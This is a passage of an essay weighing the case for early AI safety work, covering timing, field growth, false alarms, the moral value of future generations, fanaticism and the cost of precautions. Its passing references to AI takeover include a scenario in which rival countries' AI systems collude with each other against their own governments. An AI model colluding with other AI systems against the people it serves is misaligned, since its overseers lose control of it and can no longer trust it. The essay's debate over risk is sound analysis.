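These examples show how much harm delay can do when people already know what to do. Earlier generations knew how to build houses and nuclear power stations, and they could see the debt growing. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, are discussing a danger whose form nobody can yet describe. The antibiotics example comes closest to answering this objection, because doctors could have prescribed fewer antibiotics without knowing which bacteria would become resistant. The project's position is that the benefits of acting shrink as a danger becomes harder to foresee, but do not disappear.

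### Ord on what to do first

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) separates the kinds of work that are worth more if done early from those that are worth more if done late, whereas the argument so far is about whether to start or postpone safety work as a whole.

Ord's reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one type of AI safer may later find that another type was the real danger, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that new tools have made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

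Other work is worth more early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner wastes less effort. A person who trains early has more years to use the training. Work that attracts people to a field can have a growing effect, because some newcomers will attract others. He thought such work could be worth ten times as much early on.

If a field grows by 10% a year, its size after 20 years is:

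1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times its original size

Hanson's dozen trackers would become about 80 people. Money in an ordinary investment grows more slowly, and Ord expected it to buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Someone who wants the largest effort in 20 years may therefore do better to build a field now than to save the money, as long as the field keeps growing. Ord warned that growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and that a field growing too fast may lose its original purpose or collapse.

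He also considered work that people must do in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Such work favours an early start, but he was less certain of this than of anything else in the analysis. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than Dai's century.

Ord did not want to postpone all specific research, because some of it can show whether a danger is real or make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. One commenter added that people who only talk about doing research will attract others who like to talk about it. Another suggested trying several projects to find out which are promising. Both points make field-building and research harder to separate than Ord's analysis suggests.

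### Projects that pay off slowly

A long wait also gives slow projects time to succeed. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord estimated that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write and publish it. He gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. If the book would be useless in that case and fully effective otherwise, it keeps 80% of the value it would have had without the deadline:

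(1 − 0.2) × 100% = 80%

Someone who puts the chance at 1% should expect the book to keep 99% of its value. Near-term sceptics therefore have more reason than Ord to support slow projects, provided they agree the danger is real.

Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI might be too close. He now thinks it was one of the best things he has done. He also mentions Allan Dafoe, who about ten years earlier was trying to found the field of AI governance, which Ord had never heard of. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these examples knowing they had succeeded, so they show that slow projects can work but don't tell us how often they do.

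He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. Fewer people work on safety now than probably will later, which also favours projects with quicker results.

He thinks it would be a mistake to wait for the experts to agree on a date, because they probably won't agree until the events are upon them, and by then only the crudest responses would be available. But if people expect a long wait, he thinks they should spend less on plans that depend on today's companies, politicians or technology, since all of these may be different when transformative AI arrives.

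### Spreading effort across possible dates

A sceptic who thinks AI will probably come late may still want to prepare for the chance that it comes early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, set out a way to compare the two cases. He counted AI as early if it reached roughly human level within 20 years, and late if it did so in the 50 years after that.

Only people working now can help if AI comes early, while many others will have time to help if it comes late. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving the safety problem rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it. Under this assumption, each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of success, so one more researcher adds a tenth as much in a field of 1,000 as in a field of 100.

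He compared a little extra work on early AI with the same amount on late AI by multiplying three ratios. He collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes early, compared with late | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Usefulness of today's work if AI comes early, compared with late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
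| Total work that late AI will receive, compared with early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Extra work on early AI was therefore about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI, although his colleagues thought early AI was much less likely.

His second model assumed that work done now attracts more work later, so a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger. The comparison then depends on how likely each scenario is and how much work people have already done on it. With the median estimates, extra work on late AI came out about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

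The figures are very uncertain. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the table gives a ratio of about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. A convinced near-term sceptic would also change the first ratio. Under the first model, with the other medians unchanged, work on late AI is the better choice if early AI is less than about a fifteenth as likely as late AI.

Both models compare kinds of work that people could do now, so accepting the low ratio gives a sceptic a reason to prepare for late AI, for example by training researchers, but not to wait. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* compares spending now with spending later and concludes that funders should probably spend more now. It assumes a significant probability of AGI in the next few decades, so someone who expects AGI to take several centuries need not accept its conclusion.

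### The cost of false alarms

Early work can do harm if it comes with warnings that turn out to be wrong. Hanson compares people who worry about AI with enthusiasts for space colonisation, who have been saying for 50 years that its time has come. He fears that when that time does come, people will be too used to the claim to believe it. He thinks the same could happen with AI, since people have been warning for 70 years or more that the robots are about to arrive.

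A warning can fail in this way even if its probability is correct. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of arriving in each decade, and experts say so at the start of each one. The chance that nothing happens for 50 years is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If nothing did happen, most people would probably remember five false alarms, even though the experts' estimate was right each time.

Forecasting a date makes this worse. Ord thinks most people hear a forecast year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. Cotton-Barratt saw a similar danger if work on the possibility of AI arriving early grew too large and looked like a confident prediction that it would. He thought people could guard against this, but that fear of looking silly was already keeping researchers away from unlikely scenarios that deserved more attention.

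Hanson advises saying that a pipe could break and someone ought to fix it, rather than that it will break soon. He admits that a hundred cautious experts cannot control what 100,000 enthusiasts say on their behalf. Careful warnings may also fail to prompt action. He thinks computer security experts describe the dangers in their field about right, but most firms ignore them because other business seems more urgent.

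The harm done by false alarms is a good reason to be careful about public campaigns. It is a much weaker reason to avoid research, training or monitoring, which people can do without telling anyone that disaster is near. Dismissing a real risk also does harm. The AI Futures Project accepts that some scares prove unfounded, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. But it points out that in early March 2020 some people treated a Covid pandemic as too speculative to worry about, when the conditions for one were already in place.

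### Which work can wait?

The arguments for starting and for waiting mostly apply to different tasks. Suppose transformative AI is 30 to 60 years away.

| Kind of work | When to start | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking AI progress and agreeing on warning signs | Now | Anyone who plans to wait needs to know when to stop waiting |
| Training researchers and building a field | Now | Training takes years, and early members can recruit others |
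| Building regulators and starting treaty talks | Early | Governments may need decades to agree |
| Studying problems common to many learning systems | Early | Some steps must follow others, and the results may survive a change of design |
| Testing and securing today's systems | Now, for today's dangers | It teaches useful skills, but the methods may not suit later machines |
| Designing safeguards for a particular future machine | Later | Nobody yet knows how it will work |
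| Setting exact technical limits in law | Later | The right limits depend on the machine |
| Public campaigns that name a date | Later, if ever | A wrong date makes the next warning harder to believe |

The fourth row is the most doubtful. Alexander and Dai think researchers can make progress on general problems before the machines exist, while Hanson thinks abstract descriptions give them too little to work with. A sensible compromise is to fund a modest amount of this research and expand whatever proves useful on existing systems. This would waste little if Hanson is right and give later researchers a starting point if he is wrong.

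The table would change if the wait were longer. A field cannot grow by 10% a year for three centuries, and a regulator set up now might drift from its purpose long before anyone needed it. If the danger were that far away, Hanson's dozen trackers might be most of what was worth funding.

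## Does a small chance of catastrophe justify effort now?

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all of them, an effort that cuts the risk by a thousandth of itself, from 1% to 0.999%, saves 82,000 lives in expectation:

8,200,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 82,000

This leaves out everyone not yet born. *Paper summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on the case for longtermism, uses a 2020 estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that the best ways of helping people now save about one life for every $4,000. At that price, saving 82,000 people would cost $328 million, so a project that cut the risk by a thousandth for less would be a better use of the money.

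The figure falls quickly under less favourable assumptions. If the project has only a one-in-ten chance of working, it saves 8,200 lives in expectation. If the danger is also thirty years away and the project's effect halves every decade, an eighth of that remains, or about 1,000 lives. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12%, like the median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration, would get about 120 lives. At $4,000 a life, that would justify spending roughly $500,000. Many people alive now will have died of other causes within thirty years, so over long periods it makes more sense to count whoever is alive when the danger comes.

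The least certain number is the thousandth, the assumed reduction in risk. A high risk means there is a lot to gain from reducing it, but it does not show that any particular project would do so, and some projects might increase it.

### Chappell's 1% principle

Chappell thinks people should take precautions if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that "we can't be confident humanity would survive". He wrote the argument for people who think AI safety is not worth discussing, and he leaves open what the precautions should be. When other philosophers dismiss the danger, he often cannot tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore a non-negligible risk, and he finds both views unreasonable.

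His 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, the risk of extinction is 0.1%. Reducing that risk by a thousandth of its value would save 8,200 lives in expectation.

Fergusq, the AI researcher who disputed Chappell's 1%, added that the conclusion would not follow even if the figure were right. Fergusq argued that AI risk is not neglected, because large companies, universities and some governments already work on it, and that nobody can make much progress on it, because nobody can study a technology that does not exist. Both objections concern the thousandth in the opening calculation. The first is doubtful, at least for technical work, since the AI Futures Project cites an estimate that about 300 researchers worldwide were working on extinction risk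 and alignment in late 2022, with a projected rise to 500 by 2025. The second is a stronger form of Hanson's objection.

Some of the firmest critics of AI forecasts agree that 1% would be a high risk. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would require governments to multiply their spending on the problem and consider stopping AI development altogether. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. They reject such estimates because they consider them guesses that nobody can justify.

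### Pascal's mugging

People who think the danger is remote sometimes compare the argument for acting on it to Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. You don't believe him, so he keeps raising the reward. If you maximise expected value, you will eventually hand over the wallet, however unlikely you think he is to pay.

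A 1% chance of disaster is very different from the mugger's offer in Pascal's mugging. People buy insurance against less likely events, and an engineer who found that a bridge had a 1% chance of collapsing would close it. The mugger also gives no evidence for his promise and can make the reward as large as he needs.

Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on Chappell's post, thought the two cases were closer than this. Bouchard pointed out that far more scholars believe in Hinduism than in AGI arriving soon, and that the stakes would be very large if Hinduism were true, and asked whether everyone should therefore give it more than a 1% chance. David Mathers replied that supernatural claims conflict with scientific findings, whereas advanced AI does not, and that some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. His reply is a good reason to treat the two claims differently, but it does not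 show that 1% is the right probability for AI.

These arguments also depend on the chance that a particular effort makes the difference between survival and extinction, which can be extremely small. In the opening calculation, the project's chance is only 1 in 100,000. In Tarsney's example, the chance for a million dollars is two in a hundred trillion. A person can take a 1% risk seriously and still wonder whether an effort so unlikely to succeed is worth making.

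### Counting future generations

Longtermists reply that even a tiny reduction in risk is very valuable because so many people could live in the future. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley add that a consequence matters morally just as much if it happens later. They conclude that in many situations the long-run effects of an action are its most important feature, a view called strong longtermism. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) list reducing the risk of early human extinction as one way to influence the far future.

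Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, put numbers on the argument. In a passage that Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes, he values the future at more than 10¹⁶ human lives, without counting any that people might live on other planets or as software. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then save the equivalent of at least 100 million lives:

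10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

On the same assumptions, the project in the opening calculation would save 100 billion lives instead of 82,000. A sceptic who divided the risk by a thousand would still get 100 million lives.

The argument depends on moral premises that many people reject. *Paper summary* mentions the view that we should make people's lives go well but have no reason to bring more people into existence. On that view, the absence of future generations would not be much of a loss. Someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness might not want to prolong it.

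### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the moral premises for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. If humanity survives this century, it still has to survive later ones. In *High risk, low reward*, he calculates what difference this makes, starting from a model by Ord.

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Weighting each century by the chance that humanity survives it gives the expected value of the whole future:

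*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore:

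*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more of it, but humanity will probably not last as long afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. Removing all of it is worth one century, even if the future could last for millions of years.

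This is far less than Bostrom's figure but still a lot. Cutting the risk by a thousandth would be worth a thousandth of a century, or about five weeks of life for each of 8.2 billion people, which is 820 million years in total. The 82,000 lives in the opening calculation amount to only about 3 million years, if each person would otherwise have lived another 40. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, and that his model gives little reason to doubt projects that are already worthwhile for people alive today. He disputes the claim that the work has astronomical value. A project that removed only a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and he thinks lifting several people out of poverty could be worth more.

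Thorstad tried several changes to the model. In one, the *n*th century is worth *n* times as much as the first, so removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*/*r*, where *v* is the value of the first century and *r* is the risk per century. A 10% cut is then worth half a century when the risk is 20%, but 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. In another, all centuries have equal value, but the work permanently reduces the risk in every century by 10%. Starting from a 20% risk, this is worth only five-ninths of a century.

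In these versions, people who think the risk is high have less reason to reduce it for the sake of distant generations, because they expect a shorter future. A sceptic about AI could therefore find the argument from future generations more persuasive than someone who thinks the risk is high in every century.

### Would the danger pass?

Humanity could face a high risk now and still have a long future if the risk later falls. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table gives the value of removing 10% of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and then drops permanently.

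| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 27 | 3 |

Reducing the risk now has large value only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger for one weekend, so it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving. The second is in danger for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time that remains.

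Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a large fall in later risk. One is that humanity may become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope, but he thinks they say too little about how that would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Another is closer cooperation between countries, which would help because each would stop considering only its own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would make survival at most twenty times as important to whoever was in charge as it is to those countries' governments now. He thinks the later risk would have to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

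The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to people and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, under certain conditions, this spending drives the risk of catastrophe towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but points out that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

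Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but those account for little of the risk of catastrophe. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop a machine able to take over the Earth.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility, that AI itself could end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. For AI takeover, this possibility matters most. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes risks that continue as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from risks confined to a single transition. The arrival of superintelligence may be such a transition. If humanity gets through it still in control of the machines, the danger might not return, and trustworthy AI might also protect people from other threats.

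The same post argues that nobody has to be confident of this. Its author puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, and thinks that is enough. Thorstad's own figures support the point. By itself, a 5% chance that the most favourable entry in the table is correct makes the 10% cut worth eight centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. When a commenter asked why 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement.

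The transition view is hardest to reconcile with a long series of AI risks. If every generation of machines, or every new developer, brings another chance of takeover, surviving the first powerful systems does little to make the future safe.

### Should tiny chances of vast value guide us?

Someone who justifies effort now by the enormous size of the future may have to accept the mugger's reasoning after all. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom found that reducing risk by even a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point was worth more than saving billions of lives. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if a small enough chance of a large enough good always outweighs a certain, ordinary good.

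Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe how a series of reasonable choices can lead someone to give up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. A dying person holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that chance, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and will almost certainly die that night.

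Beckstead and Thomas argue that every response to these trades has a serious drawback. A person who accepts them all is reckless. A person who refuses at some point has to turn down a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes "better than" an unreliable guide to choice.

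Hayden Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. If we reject it, then at some point a tiny fall in probability outweighs any increase in the reward, which he finds implausible. Bradley Monton rejects maximising expected value in such cases and argues that people can rationally treat a very small probability as zero.

Monton's approach deals with the mugger but works less well when many small efforts address the same risk. Suppose a thousand projects would each remove a thousandth of a 1% risk of catastrophe. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, so someone with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would ignore them all, even though together they would remove the whole risk. Applying the threshold to the combined effort gives a more sensible answer, but people then need a rule for which efforts to combine.

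If the chance of an AI takeover is 1%, the number of people alive today is enough to justify a substantial effort to prevent it, however this dispute is settled. The dispute matters for someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion but wants to act anyway because of the size of the future.

### Are the probabilities any good?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probability that all these calculations start from. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works here. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but no past events resemble an AI takeover closely enough. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Forecasters are left with personal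 judgement, and their estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence that their estimates of very small risks are accurate, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

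"AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show that. The essay compares it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements resolved the question. When an analyst gives a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, the uncertainty comes mostly from events that have not happened yet, so more research would not remove it.

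The asteroid is an odd example to use against precautions. While the estimate was 2%, the sensible response was to take more measurements quickly, since engineers would have needed all the remaining time if the asteroid had been on course to hit Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research on AI risks, but they object to restricting AI on the basis of a probability estimate. They believe a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

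The AI Futures Project replied that the two kinds of risk differ only in degree. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The project also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard unevenly. They want governments to address AI's effects on social trust, for example, though nobody has a precise model of those effects either.

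The project's main example is Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers" looked at how fast it was spreading and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes were unlikely, because the world usually changes slowly and simple models often fail. Cowen noted that research on forecasting often favours the base-raters' approach, though he was becoming more worried himself. On the project's account, the base-raters' mistake was to treat uncertainty as a reason to behave as if they were safe.

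The comparison with COVID-19 supports acting before there is proof, but it makes AI forecasts seem more reliable than they are. By March 2020, epidemiologists had weeks of case counts and centuries of earlier epidemics to learn from. Researchers can measure how quickly AI is improving, but they have no past takeovers, even small ones, from which to estimate the chance of a large one.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay raised a different difficulty, which is that a forecast of 1% for AI may already assume that people will do a great deal of safety work. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth and everyone expected engineers to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. For asteroids, we can instead estimate what would happen if nobody did anything. The reader thought this was hopeless for AI,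 because people have to build the dangerous machines in the first place and companies try to make them controllable as part of making a good product.

### Putting a number on ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than one number. The brief uses a six-sided die as an example. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so the chance of rolling a star might be anything from one in six to four in six, depending on the other three sides.

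Lohn calls the first figure belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the second plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between the two represents ignorance. A person asked to give a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that answer doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

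For AI, an expert would divide 100% between evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it will not, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of a catastrophe by dividing the first share by the sum of the first two.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

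Two people can both give a p(doom) of 25% even if one claims to know everything relevant and the other almost nothing. Separating the evidence for catastrophe from the evidence against it and from what is unknown can also change what a disagreement seems to be about. In the 2023 collaboration, the probabilities given by the sceptics and the concerned group differed by a factor of 250. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have agreed exactly on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they did not know. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them about these separately.

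The approach describes uncertainty better than it guides decisions. If the opening calculation used the second expert's rating for the strength of the evidence, cutting the risk by a thousandth would save about 8,000 lives. If it used the expert's rating for plausibility, the same cut would save about 8 million. A government would still have to decide which figure to act on, and that choice would matter more than most disagreements about p(doom).

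Lohn also acknowledges that two standard rules for combining experts' judgments can give quite different answers, and that experts have had less practice with questions about the strength of evidence than with probabilities. The brief therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The extra questions would take almost no effort, and the answers would at least show when a precise-looking number is based on very little evidence.

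### What precaution costs

Precautions can also cause deaths. Suppose a restriction on AI cuts a 1% risk of extinction by a thousandth, which saves 82,000 lives in expectation, but also delays by one year a treatment that would save 100,000 lives annually. The restriction would then do more harm than good, at least for people alive today.

Narayanan and Kapoor think some restrictions would increase the danger they were meant to reduce. They are most critical of nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on releasing models openly. If most products relied on a few models, one flaw could affect all of them, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer independent researchers could study the models, and defenders might lose tools they need against attackers who ignore the rules. As training becomes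 cheaper, governments would also need harsher measures to enforce the limits.

The AI Futures Project denies that it wants to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It expects those companies to reach dangerous capabilities first and favours regulating them or seeking treaties between countries. It also doubts that spreading AI widely would help against misaligned systems, because the defenders' AI might be misaligned too. In its scenario, the American and Chinese systems that were supposed to protect each country from the other make a deal between themselves.

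Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted those policies to work if the risk was high as well.

### Measures that pay for themselves

Many measures meet the first condition, and some may meet both. Narayanan and Kapoor list several that they expect to help however AI develops, including more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents. The AI Futures Project supports several of the same policies and regards its opponents as about 75% allies.

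Other measures defend against people as well as machines. Better security for hospitals and power grids would stop ordinary criminals, and checks on who can buy dangerous biological materials would help against terrorists who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would judge such measures by how well they address these threats. They argue that governments already spend too little on problems such as pandemics, and that treating them as AI risks could direct money to the wrong defences.

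Because of these benefits, a sceptic could support the work while believing the risk of takeover is lower than would otherwise be needed to justify it. Suppose a programme to secure power grids costs $100 million and prevents $90 million of damage from ordinary attacks. Only the remaining $10 million needs another justification. At $4,000 a life, the programme would have to save 2,500 lives in expectation, which means cutting a 1% risk of extinction by about one part in 33,000. If it prevented more than $100 million of ordinary damage, it would be worth the money even if AI could never take over.
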